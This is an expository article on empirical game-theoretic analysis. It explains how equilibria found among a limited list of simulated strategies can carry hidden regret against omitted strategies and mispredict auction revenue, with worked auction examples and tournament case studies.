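# Equilibria of restricted strategy sets and regret against omitted strategies

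## Games built from simulation and the strategies they leave out

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying auctions, markets and other strategic situations by computer simulation. An analyst writes a program that simulates the situation and chooses a list of strategies that participants might use. The analyst then runs the program on combinations of those strategies, records what each participant earns in a table, and searches the table for an equilibrium, a combination from which no participant gains by switching alone. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys applications to poker, auctions, financial trading and network defence. Analysts also use the method to compare *mechanisms*, which are sets of rules, such as auction formats, that turn participants' actions into outcomes and payments.

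The list almost always contains far fewer strategies than participants could use. An equilibrium among the listed strategies may therefore no longer hold once someone plays a better, unlisted strategy, and conclusions about the mechanism that rest on that equilibrium may then be wrong.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A *strategy* is a complete plan. In an auction, it fixes a bid for every value the player may place on the goods and everything the player may have observed so far. A *payoff* is a number measuring how well the player did. For a bidder, it is usually the value of the goods won minus the price paid. A *strategy profile* assigns one strategy to each player. Players may also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which assigns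 probabilities to pure (non-random) strategies.

A *deviation* is a switch by one player to another strategy while all others keep theirs. A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives that player the highest payoff against the others' fixed strategies. A *Nash equilibrium*, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

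Analysts measure how far a profile falls short of equilibrium by its *regret*. The regret of player $i$ at profile $\sigma$ is the most that $i$ could gain by one deviation:

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{t \in S_i} \left[ u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \right]$$

Here $u_i(\sigma)$ is player $i$'s payoff when everyone follows the profile $\sigma$, $\sigma_{-i}$ is the strategies of the other players, and $t$ ranges over $S_i$, the set of strategies available to player $i$. Regret is zero exactly when player $i$'s strategy is a best response to $\sigma_{-i}$.

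Authors differ on how to combine the individual regrets into one number for the whole profile. Wellman and colleagues take the largest, $\epsilon(\sigma) = \max_i \epsilon_i(\sigma)$. A profile with regret $\epsilon$ is then an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. Others use the sum, called NashConv, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), a paper on training strategies by machine learning. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of such training methods, describes both conventions and calls the maximum more standard in game theory. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the sum is also called *exploitability*. Unless stated otherwise, the regret of a profile means the maximum.

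### From the real situation to the empirical game

Solving a game analytically requires writing its payoffs as equations, and for most auctions of practical interest those equations have no explicit solution. Armantier, Florens and Richard (2008), in *Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, point out that auction models typically have explicit solutions only under simplifying and often doubtful assumptions, such as identical, risk-neutral bidders. In one of their examples, four bidders compete for four identical units, and each bidder has a private value for the first unit and a private rate at which further units lose value. Treasury, electricity and spectrum auctions raise similar problems, yet they knew of no earlier analytic or numerical solution to the model. A program can easily simulate such an auction. It takes a strategy for each bidder, draws the private values at random,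 applies the rules and returns the payoffs. Averaging the payoffs over many runs gives an estimate of what each strategy earns against the others.

An analysis of this kind involves a real situation, such as a government's sale of radio spectrum, and three games. The *base game* is the one the simulator defines, with every strategy it allows. It may misdescribe the real situation because the programmer assumed the wrong number of bidders or the wrong spread of values. The *restricted game* keeps the simulator's rules and payoffs but limits each player to a chosen list of strategies. The *empirical game* is the restricted game with payoffs estimated from a finite number of runs. These estimates contain random error, which analysts usually assume is unbiased, as in the formal model of *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022).

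The regret formula applies to any of these games, but the regret it gives depends on which strategies $S_i$ contains. A *restricted equilibrium* is a profile with zero regret when $S_i$ contains only the listed strategies. *Full-game regret* is the regret of the same profile when a player may deviate to any strategy in the base game.

Strategy lists are short largely because simulation takes a lot of computing time. With $n$ players and $k$ strategies each, there are $k^n$ profiles. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players on each strategy matters, and the count drops to $\binom{n+k-1}{n}$, which is still 2,002 for five players with ten strategies. At 10,000 runs per profile, the analyst needs about 20 million simulations. Wellman and colleagues describe a study of a supply-chain tournament in which a single run took seven hours of processor time. The list is therefore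 typically "a small slice of the set of all strategies" (*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, 2021).

The idea of using simulation to solve a game over a deliberately limited set of strategies goes back at least to *Empirical Game Theoretic Models* (Armantier, Florens and Richard, 1998). Wellman and colleagues cite the 2000 version of that paper as the first statement of an empirical game. William Walsh and colleagues at IBM (2002) were the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of payoff tables estimated by simulation, which they applied to pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. A research group at the University of Michigan named the approach a few years later.

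### A sequential auction with three bidders

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods. The seller offers the goods one at a time in sealed-bid rounds, and the highest bidder in each round wins and pays their bid. A strategy in the base game could depend on everything a bidder has seen in earlier rounds, but the example uses only one simple rule. Before each round, the bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of the goods already won, assuming no further wins, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. Suppose one good is worth 40 to a bidder and two goods are worth 60. After one win, the next good adds 20, so at a fraction of 0.3 the bid is 6.

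The three fractions on the list are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Because the bidders are interchangeable, there are ten distinct profiles, and Wellman and colleagues ran each one 10,000 times. The table shows one bidder's average payoff, by its own fraction (rows) and the fractions of the other two (columns).

| Own fraction | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
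| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

The column headed "0.3, 0.3" holds the deviation payoffs for the profile in which all three bid 0.3. A bidder who stays at 0.3 earns 51.5, one who switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. Switching to another listed fraction therefore lowers the bidder's payoff, so the profile is a restricted equilibrium. It is also the only pure one. Bidding 0.7 earns less than bidding 0.5 in every column, so a bidder who wants the highest payoff never bids 0.7. In the columns without a 0.7, bidding 0.3 always earns more than bidding 0.5, though in one of them only by 36.9 to 36.8.

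Other profiles have positive regret, and its size depends on whether one takes the maximum or the sum of the bidders' possible gains. When one bidder is at 0.3 and two are at 0.7, each of the two at 0.7 earns 25.6 and would earn 39.8 by switching to 0.3, a gain of 14.2. The bidder at 0.3 could gain 1.9 by moving to 0.5. The regret of the profile is therefore 14.2 using the maximum and 30.3 using the sum.

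Wellman and colleagues later add a fourth fraction, 0.4, to show how an analyst might estimate payoffs without further simulation. Against two bidders at 0.3, the midpoint between the payoffs for 0.3 and 0.5 gives an estimate of 47.85 for 0.4. Simulation gave 50.48, more than two and a half points higher. That is still about one point below the 51.5 earned by bidding at 0.3, so 0.3 remains an equilibrium when 0.4 is added.

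The equilibrium fraction, 0.3, is however the lowest on the list. Against two bidders at 0.3, a bidder's payoff rises as its own fraction falls, from 28.9 at 0.7 to 44.2 at 0.5, 50.48 at 0.4 and 51.5 at 0.3. The shrinking gains suggest that the best fraction is near 0.3, but four payoffs are not enough to show which side of 0.3 it is on. Wellman and colleagues test nothing below 0.3 in this game, and nothing between 0.3 and 0.4. A parabola through the three highest payoffs peaks near 0.33, about a quarter of a point above 51.5, which would be a small profitable deviation, though the miss at 0.4 is a reason to put little trust in a fitted curve. The list also omits other kinds of rule, such as bidding a lower fraction in the opening round, when two more chances remain, than in the last. Wellman and colleagues present the game as an illustration and acknowledge that the bidding rule is limited.

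The equilibrium also depends on the number of bidders. In a five-bidder version with the same three fractions, each bidder earns 37.6 when all bid 0.3, and one who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2. The profile that was an equilibrium among three bidders now has a regret of 1.6. An analyst who simulated three bidders for an auction that drew five would misjudge the equilibrium even with a perfect list of strategies, because the base game would have the wrong number of players.

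### Sampling error and omission

If all three bidders choose 0.5, each earns an average of 36.8, while a bidder who switches to 0.3 earns 36.9. This margin is so narrow that a slight sampling error in either average could hide a second equilibrium at 0.5. More runs would settle the question, since the averages converge on the true payoffs. The standard error bounds are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

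Wellman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 100 randomly generated auction games with three bidders, four goods and the fractions 0, 0.5 and 1. They checked which of the 27 pure profiles looked like approximate equilibria after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs per profile. At 100 runs, many profiles that were not equilibria at all passed, but these steadily disappeared as the runs increased. If every estimated payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, an exact equilibrium of the empirical game has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$ in the restricted game, because the gain from a deviation is the difference between two payoffs, each off by at most $\epsilon$.

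That guarantee covers only the listed strategies. A million more runs of the same ten profiles would estimate the 51.5 to a few more decimal places but give no information about what a bidder earns at 0.2. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, an analyst who listed only cooperation would find mutual cooperation in equilibrium, and could measure its payoff of 3 to any precision without learning that a defector would earn 5.

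*Omitted-strategy bias* is a convenient label for the error in a conclusion that comes from leaving relevant strategies off the list. The label is descriptive and not an established term. "Bias" fits because the error does not average out, and in the case of regret it also has a known direction. A longer list gives the maximum in the regret formula more strategies to range over, so the regret of a given profile can rise or stay the same as the list grows, but it cannot fall. If $X$ is a list that contains the strategies in $\sigma$, $X'$ is a longer list that includes $X$, and $\Gamma$ is the base game, then

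$$\epsilon^{X}(\sigma) \le \epsilon^{X'}(\sigma) \le \epsilon^{\Gamma}(\sigma)$$

where the superscript marks the set from which deviations may come. Regret within the list is only a lower bound on full-game regret.

Omitting strategies can bias conclusions about the mechanism in either direction. When all three bidders in the example use the same fraction, its size doesn't affect who wins, but prices are proportional to it. If bidders actually settled at 0.2, the seller would take in a third less than an analysis based on 0.3 predicts, whereas a rule with higher bids would bring in more than predicted.

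Leaving out strategies does not always do harm. Armantier and colleagues prove that restricted equilibria over ever richer sets of strategies have a subsequence that approaches an equilibrium of the unrestricted game, provided that the sets eventually come arbitrarily close to every strategy and that some continuity and compactness conditions hold. In their simplest auction, with each bidder restricted to a bidding curve made of two straight pieces, a bidder free to use any curve gained only 0.10 per cent. But the theorem applies to a sequence of growing sets, so it does not guarantee that an equilibrium over three hand-picked fractions of a single bidding rule is close to an equilibrium of the unrestricted game.

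## How an equilibrium of a short list goes wrong

A restricted equilibrium has zero regret on its list, so any regret it has in the base game comes entirely from omitted strategies. In symbols, let $X_i$ be the strategies listed for player $i$, let $S_i$ be all the strategies that the base game allows, and let $\sigma$ be a restricted equilibrium. Then

$$\epsilon_i^{\Gamma}(\sigma) = \max\left(0,\ \max_{t \in S_i \setminus X_i} \left[ u_i(t, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \right]\right)$$

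We cannot calculate this number from the payoff table, but in a game simple enough to solve by hand we can work it out exactly and compare the restricted equilibrium with the true one.

### A first-price auction with two bidders

Two bidders compete for one item. Each privately knows what the item is worth to them, and the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. The bidders are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average profit. In the base game, a strategy is any rule that turns a value into a bid. Suppose an analyst lists only three such rules: bidding 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 times one's value.

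A bidder with value $v$ who bids the fraction $a$ makes a profit of $(1-a)v$ on winning. If the opponent bids a fraction $b$ that is at least as large as $a$, the bidder wins whenever the opponent's value is below $av/b$, which happens with probability $av/b$. The average of $v^2$ is 1/3, so the expected payoff is

$$u(a, b) = \frac{a(1-a)}{3b} \qquad (a \le b)$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, the bidder wins for certain once $av$ exceeds $b$, the opponent's highest possible bid, and the expected payoff becomes $(1-a)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{b^2}{6a^2}\right)$. The two formulas give the payoff table for the list, with the bidder's fraction in the rows and the opponent's in the columns.

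| Own fraction | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| 0.8 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

Bidding 0.7 earns the most in every column, so it also earns the most against any random mixture of the three. In the list's only equilibrium, both bidders use 0.7 and each earns 0.100. This equilibrium looks unusually secure because a bidder limited to this list would not need to predict the opponent's choice.

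One bidder may now use any rule, while the opponent still bids 0.7 of their value. The opponent's bids are uniform between 0 and 0.7, so a bid of $x$ in that range wins with probability $x/0.7$ and earns $(v-x)x/0.7$ on average, which is highest at $x = v/2$. Bids above 0.7 only raise the price, since a bid of 0.7 already wins for certain. No bidding rule can therefore do better than the omitted fraction 0.5, which earns $0.25/2.1 = 0.119$ on average. The restricted equilibrium has a full-game regret of 0.019, or 19 per cent of what each bidder earns in it.

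### The error in revenue

When both bidders bid the same fraction of their values, the one with the higher value wins. The higher of two uniform values averages 2/3, so the seller's expected revenue when both bid 0.7 of their values is $0.7 \times 2/3 = 0.467$.

The analyst might compare this with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the other bidder's bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so bidding their full value is a best response to anything the opponent might do. If both bidders do this, the seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. The first-price auction therefore appears to raise 40 per cent more revenue, and the analyst would recommend it.

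In fact the two formats earn the same. Kagel and Levin describe this as a well-known theoretical result, the revenue-equivalence theorem, which holds for risk-neutral bidders with independent private values. As *Price Manipulability in First-Price Auctions* (2022) explains, the theorem equates more than total revenue. A bidder with a given value also makes the same average payment in both formats, and this is enough to find the equilibrium bid. With two uniform values, a bidder with value $v$ wins with probability $v$. The average payment in the second-price auction is

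$$v \cdot v - \int_0^v z\,dz = \frac{v^2}{2}$$

In the first-price auction, the bidder pays the equilibrium bid $\beta(v)$ with probability $v$. Setting $v\beta(v)$ equal to $v^2/2$ gives $\beta(v) = v/2$, so the true equilibrium fraction is 0.5. Revenue is $0.5 \times 2/3 = 1/3$, as in the second-price auction.

A seller would receive 0.467 from two bidders who both used 0.7. The mistake is predicting that both would use it. Omitting a strategy therefore causes a different kind of error from sampling. Wellman and colleagues point out that if every payoff estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then common measures of the players' total welfare at any given profile are also within $\epsilon$ of the truth. Accurate payoffs do not correct the prediction, however, if the analyst has chosen the wrong profile.

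As in the three-bidder auction, the equilibrium fraction is the lowest on the list, which is a sign of the problem. But an equilibrium in the middle of a list can be just as wrong. Suppose the list is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Against an opponent at 0.7, a bidder earns 0.076 at 0.2, 0.100 at 0.7 and 0.040 at 0.9. So 0.7 is again an equilibrium, with the same regret as before, even though the list now has fractions on both sides of it. This list also has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders use 0.2 and the seller receives only 0.133. Neither prediction is close to the true revenue of 0.333, which lies between them.

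### Small regret and large errors

The size of the two errors depends on how far the list is from the true equilibrium. Let $b$ be the lowest fraction on the list, and suppose that $b$ is at least 0.5. Against an opponent who bids the fraction $b$, a bid of $x$ up to $b$ earns

$$\frac{(v-x)x}{b} = \frac{v^2}{4b} - \frac{(x - v/2)^2}{b}$$

The first term is the most that a bidder with value $v$ can earn, and the second is the loss from bidding something other than $v/2$. Every listed fraction produces a bid of at least $v/2$, and the payoff falls as the bid rises above $v/2$, so the lowest listed fraction earns the most. The same reasoning applies when the opponent uses any other listed fraction. The only equilibrium on the list therefore has both bidders using $b$.

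Its regret is the average of the second term when $x = bv$. Since $v^2$ averages 1/3,

$$\text{regret} = \frac{(b - 1/2)^2}{3b} = \frac{(2b-1)^2}{12b}$$

Revenue at this equilibrium is $2b/3$ instead of 1/3, so

$$\text{revenue error} = \frac{2b-1}{3}$$

Regret depends on the square of $2b-1$, the distance from the true equilibrium, while the revenue error depends on $2b-1$ itself. Regret therefore shrinks much faster than the revenue error as $b$ approaches 0.5.

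| Lowest listed fraction | Payoff per bidder | Regret | Regret as share of payoff | Revenue | Revenue error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.0190 | 19% | 0.467 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.133 | 0.0056 | 4.2% | 0.400 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 0.150 | 0.0015 | 1.0% | 0.367 | 10% |
| 0.51 | 0.163 | 0.00007 | 0.04% | 0.340 | 2% |

At 0.55, switching to the best strategy in the entire base game would raise a bidder's payoff by only 1 per cent, but predicted revenue is 10 per cent too high. If $r$ is regret as a share of payoff and $e$ is the revenue error as a share of true revenue, the two formulas combine into $r = e^2/(1-e^2)$. For small errors, $e$ is roughly the square root of $r$. To know revenue to within 1 per cent, an analyst would have to bring regret down to about 0.01 per cent of payoff. If separate simulation runs estimate the payoffs from staying and from switching, detecting a gain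 that small takes about 10,000 times as many runs as detecting a gain of 1 per cent.

This gap exists partly because payoffs are nearly flat around a best response. A bidder who bids slightly too much wins slightly more often, and near the best bid this almost makes up for the higher price. But if both bidders bid 10 per cent more, the seller's revenue rises by the full 10 per cent.

Regret also measures the gain from one player switching alone, but the outcome depends on what everyone does. When both bidders use 0.55, a bidder who switches alone to 0.5 gains 0.0015. If both switch, each earns 0.167 instead of 0.150, a gain eleven times as large. So even when a bidder gains little by switching alone, payoffs to the bidders and the seller can change considerably if both bidders switch.

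Real bidders may not bother to change their behaviour for an extra 1 per cent, so 0.55 could be a reasonable forecast, but the same is true of many other profiles. When both bidders use a fraction $b$ below 0.5, a similar calculation gives a regret of $(2b-1)^2/6$. At 0.45 this is about 0.9 per cent of payoff, and revenue is 0.300. If bidders ignore gains of about 1 per cent, revenue could be anywhere from 0.300 to 0.367. Low regret therefore cannot support a ranking of two auction formats whose revenues differ by less than the width of that range.

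Experimental economists argued over the same flatness in the 1980s and 1990s, after laboratory subjects in first-price auctions failed to bid as equilibrium theory predicted. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) suggested that judging subjects by the expected payoff they gave up was more natural than judging them by how far their bids were from the predicted ones. By that standard, he found the evidence too weak to reject the simple models. Cox, Smith and Walker disputed that premise in a comment with the same title and defended their own research, which had tested the theory with bids. For conclusions about a mechanism, the right measure depends on the question. Forgone payoff measures a bidder's incentive to change the bid, but a seller's revenue depends on the bids.

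### Efficiency is less sensitive

Some outcomes respond less sharply to small regret than revenue does. In the two-bidder auction, the bidder with the higher value wins whenever both use the same fraction, so the winner's value averages 2/3 whether that fraction is 0.5 or 0.9. An analyst who asked only whether the item goes to the bidder who values it most would have got the right answer from the list 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

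That example depends on the bidders being alike, since with different value distributions the bidder with the lower value may bid more aggressively and win. There is a weaker guarantee for the general case. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) gives a proof that every equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the highest possible total value, however much the bidders differ. (Total value here means the bidders' profits plus the seller's revenue.)

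A simpler argument, which gives a bound of one half, shows why such results change little when regret is small. Let $v$ be the highest value among the bidders and $p$ the highest bid. If $p$ is below $v/2$, the bidder with value $v$ could have bid $v/2$, won, and made a profit of $v/2$. Otherwise, that bid would have earned at least zero. In both cases it earns at least $v/2 - p$, and the other bidders also earn at least zero by bidding half their values. In equilibrium, each bidder earns on average at least as much as they would by bidding half their value, so total profits plus revenue are on average at least half the highest value. If each of $n$ bidders has regret of up to $\epsilon$, this bound falls by at most $n\epsilon$.

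The argument compares each player's payoff with the payoff from a single deviation, bidding half of one's value. A restricted equilibrium therefore satisfies the same efficiency bound as long as every bidder's list includes that strategy, whatever else the analyst has left out. The bound is loose, though, since it allows a loss of up to half the possible value.

Bounds are tighter for large markets. Hartline, Shah and von Allmen (2026), in *Robust Analysis of First-Price Auctions with Large Supply*, study auctions with many identical units in which each bidder wants one. As the number of units grows, the share of total value lost at a profile with regret $\epsilon$ is at most of the order of $\epsilon \log(1/\epsilon)$. Ignoring the constant factor, a regret of 0.0001 corresponds to a loss of about 0.0009, whereas a square-root relation like the one for revenue would give 0.01. The theorem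 requires independent values from a bounded range, with no part of the range too unlikely, and it assumes that nobody bids more than their value. It defines regret against every possible bid, so an analyst can't apply it to regret measured only against the bids on a list.

### Longer lists can have worse equilibria

Full-game regret need not fall steadily as strategies are added to reduce it. Patrick Jordan, Julian Schvartzman and Michael Wellman showed this in 2010 using a two-player game with four strategies, which Wellman and colleagues reproduce. The game is symmetric, so one player's payoffs describe it completely. The rows are that player's strategies and the columns are the opponent's.

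| Own strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order. With only strategy 1 on the list, both players use it and earn 1 each. A player who switched to strategy 4 would earn 4, so the regret is 3. When the analyst adds strategy 2, both players move to it and earn 2 each, but switching to strategy 4 would earn 6, so the regret rises to 4. When the analyst adds strategy 3, both move to it and earn 3 each, but switching to strategy 4 would earn 8, so the regret rises to 5. The regret falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4.

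This does not conflict with the rule that a longer list can never lower the regret of a given profile, because here the profile changes at each step. Each new strategy gives a higher payoff than the previous one, and the players' equilibrium payoff rises from 1 to 2 to 3. An analyst without access to strategy 4 would see the payoff rise steadily while the result moved further from equilibrium in the base game.

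The order in which strategies are added matters. Strategy 4 is the best response to strategy 1, so an analyst who searched for the best response first would have finished in one step. The choice of profile matters too. Both players can still use strategy 1 on the longer lists, and the regret of that profile is still 3. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* makes the general point that the lowest full-game regret of any profile on a list, which is the regret of the minimum-regret constrained profile, cannot rise as the list grows.

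### When a short list is enough

Every restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the base game if each player's list contains a base-game best response to every mixture of the other players' listed strategies. In a restricted equilibrium, each player's payoff is already at least as high as any listed strategy would give. Since one of those listed strategies is a best response in the base game, no omitted strategy can give a higher payoff.

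In the two-bidder auction, the list 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 meets this condition. If the opponent mixes among these fractions, the chance that a bid wins rises in proportion to the bid up to 0.5 and more slowly after that, so bidding half of one's value remains the best choice at every value. Three bidding rules out of infinitely many are enough to find the true equilibrium and revenue.

Adding 0.2 to this list breaks the condition. The best response to an opponent at 0.2 is to bid half of one's value but never more than 0.2, and no constant fraction does that. If both bidders use 0.2, each earns 0.267, while one who switches to 0.5 earns 0.237 and one who switches to 0.7 or 0.9 earns even less. Bidding 0.2 is therefore an equilibrium strategy for both bidders on the longer list, even though this equilibrium has a full-game regret of 0.06 and yields 60 per cent less revenue than the true one. The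 true equilibrium is still on the list, so including it does not rule out false ones. Here the false equilibrium gives both bidders a higher payoff, so an analyst who chose the one the bidders would prefer would choose wrongly.

Omission is also harmless when the listed strategies dominate the omitted ones. One strategy strictly *dominates* another if it pays more whatever the other players do. A player never gains by switching to a strategy that some listed strategy dominates, so leaving it out creates no false equilibria. It also removes no genuine ones, since no player uses a strictly dominated strategy in equilibrium. The length of a list is a poor guide to its quality. In the four-strategy game, strategy 4 dominates the other three, so a list with strategy 4 alone gives the correct answer, while a list of the other three gives a regret of 5.

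Dominance within a list is much less informative. The fraction 0.7 dominates 0.8 and 0.9 among the three original bidding rules, but an unlisted rule might still do better than 0.7. Both conditions for harmless omission concern payoffs from strategies the analyst has not simulated, so establishing them usually takes an argument about the rules of the game. Sometimes the argument is easy. In a first-price auction, for example, a bid above one's value can never produce a profit, so an analyst can safely leave such bids out when looking for a restricted equilibrium that holds in the base game.

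### Equilibria that disappear

The errors so far mostly involve false equilibria, but omission can also hide genuine ones. An equilibrium in mixed strategies disappears if any strategy it uses is missing. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose all three with equal probability. If the list contains only rock and paper, paper always wins or ties, so the restricted equilibrium is for both players to choose paper, which loses to scissors. With any other list of two, the restricted equilibrium strategy also loses to the omitted one.

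Wellman and colleagues, writing about sampling error, describe these two failures with terms from the study of search engines. *Precision* is the share of found equilibria that are genuine, and *recall* is the share of genuine equilibria that are found. The $2\epsilon$ bound on regret also applies in reverse, so a true equilibrium has an estimated regret of at most $2\epsilon$, and an analyst who keeps every profile within that bound will miss no true equilibrium. No threshold can ensure this when strategies are omitted, because profiles that use them aren't in the empirical game. For the list 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, precision and recall are both zero.

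A short list can miss equilibria of the full game (imperfect recall) even when every equilibrium it yields is also one of the full game (perfect precision). Wellman and colleagues use a standard example in which two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each earns 3 if they both attend that person's favourite, 2 if they both attend the other concert, and nothing if they go separately. If an analyst lists only Bach, the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, so its full-game regret is zero. The analyst would still be wrong to conclude that the Bach lover always does better, because both attending Stravinsky is also an equilibrium and reverses the payoffs. Full-game regret cannot detect this kind of omission because it measures only the stability of the profile being tested.

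The second-price auction has a hidden equilibrium of this kind as well. Suppose one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0. The first wins every time and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 1, the most the item could be worth to them, so neither gains by deviating. The seller's revenue is zero. An analyst who lists only truthful bidding will not find this equilibrium. It exists because truthful bidding only *weakly* dominates the other strategies, meaning that it never does worse than they do but sometimes does only as well. Leaving out weakly dominated strategies creates no false equilibria, but it can remove genuine ones. It is reasonable to ignore this one, since the second bidder gives up any chance of winning and gains nothing in return. But the prediction that a second-price auction earns 0.333 then depends on that judgement as well as on the rules.

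## Where candidate strategies come from and what each source misses

The omitted bids in the two-bidder auction were easy to find because every rule on the list was a fraction between 0 and 1. In most simulated games the missing strategies are harder to find, and which ones are missing depends on how the analyst made the list. Analysts write rules of thumb, copy strategies from earlier papers, collect tournament entries, vary a parameter, train policies by machine learning, or imitate recorded human behaviour.

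### Rules of thumb and grids

The bidding rule in the three-bidder sequential auction is a typical rule of thumb. Wellman and colleagues call it myopic because it calculates the value of the next good as if no further auctions followed, and they suggest planning for later auctions as the natural improvement. Suppose a bidder wants only one good, worth 40, and expects an average profit of 10 from bidding in the last round. Winning the second-to-last round means giving up that 10, so the bidder should value the good at 30 in that round and 40 in the last. The rule uses 40 in both rounds, whatever the fraction.

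A grid of fractions can also miss the best value, which may lie between two points or beyond the ends. If the grid is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for example, the best fraction might be 0.4 or 0.8. An automated search over the fraction can find such values. But even a finer or wider grid over one parameter holds everything else about the strategy fixed.

The supply-chain game added in 2003 to the Trading Agent Competition, an annual research tournament, is an example. Six programs run rival computer manufacturers for 220 simulated days. They buy components, assemble 16 types of PC, bid for customers' orders and try to make the most profit. Kiekintveld (2008), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, calculates that a program can bid on customers' requests in more than $10^{300}$ ways on a slow day.

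Early orders for components raised the price of later ones, so the 2003 entrants ordered earlier and earlier. Eventually they bought most of their components on the first day, before anyone knew how many computers customers would want. A team at the University of Michigan studied the problem with versions of its own program, Deep Maize, that differed only in how heavily they ordered on that day. Heavy first-day ordering was roughly an equilibrium, and it destroyed the manufacturers' profits.

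In the final round, Deep Maize used a different kind of strategy, which blocked the other programs' first-day orders. This led to a new equilibrium, and *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (2005) reports that profits rose for the whole field. An analysis that only used a finer grid of order sizes would still have predicted ruinous buying.

### Tournament entries

Programs by rival teams are less likely to miss the same strategies than programs by a single designer. Kiekintveld considers them natural candidates for an empirical game, and he values tournaments partly because varied entrants may produce strategies nobody anticipated. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, built such a game from programs teams released after the 2005 and 2006 competitions. To save computing time, they reduced the game from six players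 to three, each choosing one strategy for two of the six manufacturers. With six strategies, this cut the number of profiles from 462 to 56.

The simulations covered every combination of strategies in this smaller game, whereas a tournament tries only a few. The equilibrium Jordan and colleagues found among six programs from 2005 is a random mixture. PhantAgent has the highest probability, 40 per cent, although it had lost an average of $6.64 million in the semi-finals and failed to reach the final. TacTex, which won the tournament, has a probability of only 11 per cent.

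To test the 2005 result against 2006 programs, Jordan and colleagues computed an equilibrium of four leading 2005 programs and measured how much a player would gain by switching to each of three top 2006 programs. They did this under both years' rules, which differed slightly.

| 2006 program | Gain under 2005 rules | Gain under 2006 rules |
|---|---|---|
| PhantAgent | $5.33 million | $6.57 million |
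| TacTex | $5.07 million | $4.73 million |
| Deep Maize (semi-final version) | $4.22 million | $4.56 million |

All three switches are profitable, so the regret of the 2005 equilibrium under the 2005 rules is at least $5.33 million. That is more than the $4.74 million that TacTex averaged in winning the 2005 final. By contrast, none of the 2005 programs that Jordan and colleagues tried was a profitable switch from an equilibrium of the 2006 programs. Switching to the best of them, Mertacor, would have lost a player $0.57 million. This is good evidence that the entrants had improved in a year, but it gives little indication of how much room for improvement remained.

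Some tournament programs, including TacTex, learned from one game to the next. The simulations left this out because they treated each game separately. They also left out two of the 2005 finalists, whose programs were not available.

Another difficulty was that copies of the same program tended to compete for the same customers and components. Profiles in which all six manufacturers used one program were among the least stable. Entrants had little reason to prepare for this, since they expected to face other teams' programs, but every profile in the smaller game contained at least two copies of each program it included. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that this raises questions about their method, but add that a tournament may be wrong to ignore how a strategy fares against itself. A strategy that does badly against copies is a poor prediction for a market where competitors can imitate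 it.

Kiekintveld also warns that a tournament may lead entrants to care more about their ranking than their profit. A program that lowers its own profit by 1 and its closest rival's by 2 can be a good tournament entry, but it is a poor candidate for a game in which payoffs are profits.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Entrants who read the same research may also write similar programs. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. Each round used the payoffs from the earlier example. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The program with the highest average payoff won.

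The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63 strategies. Tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

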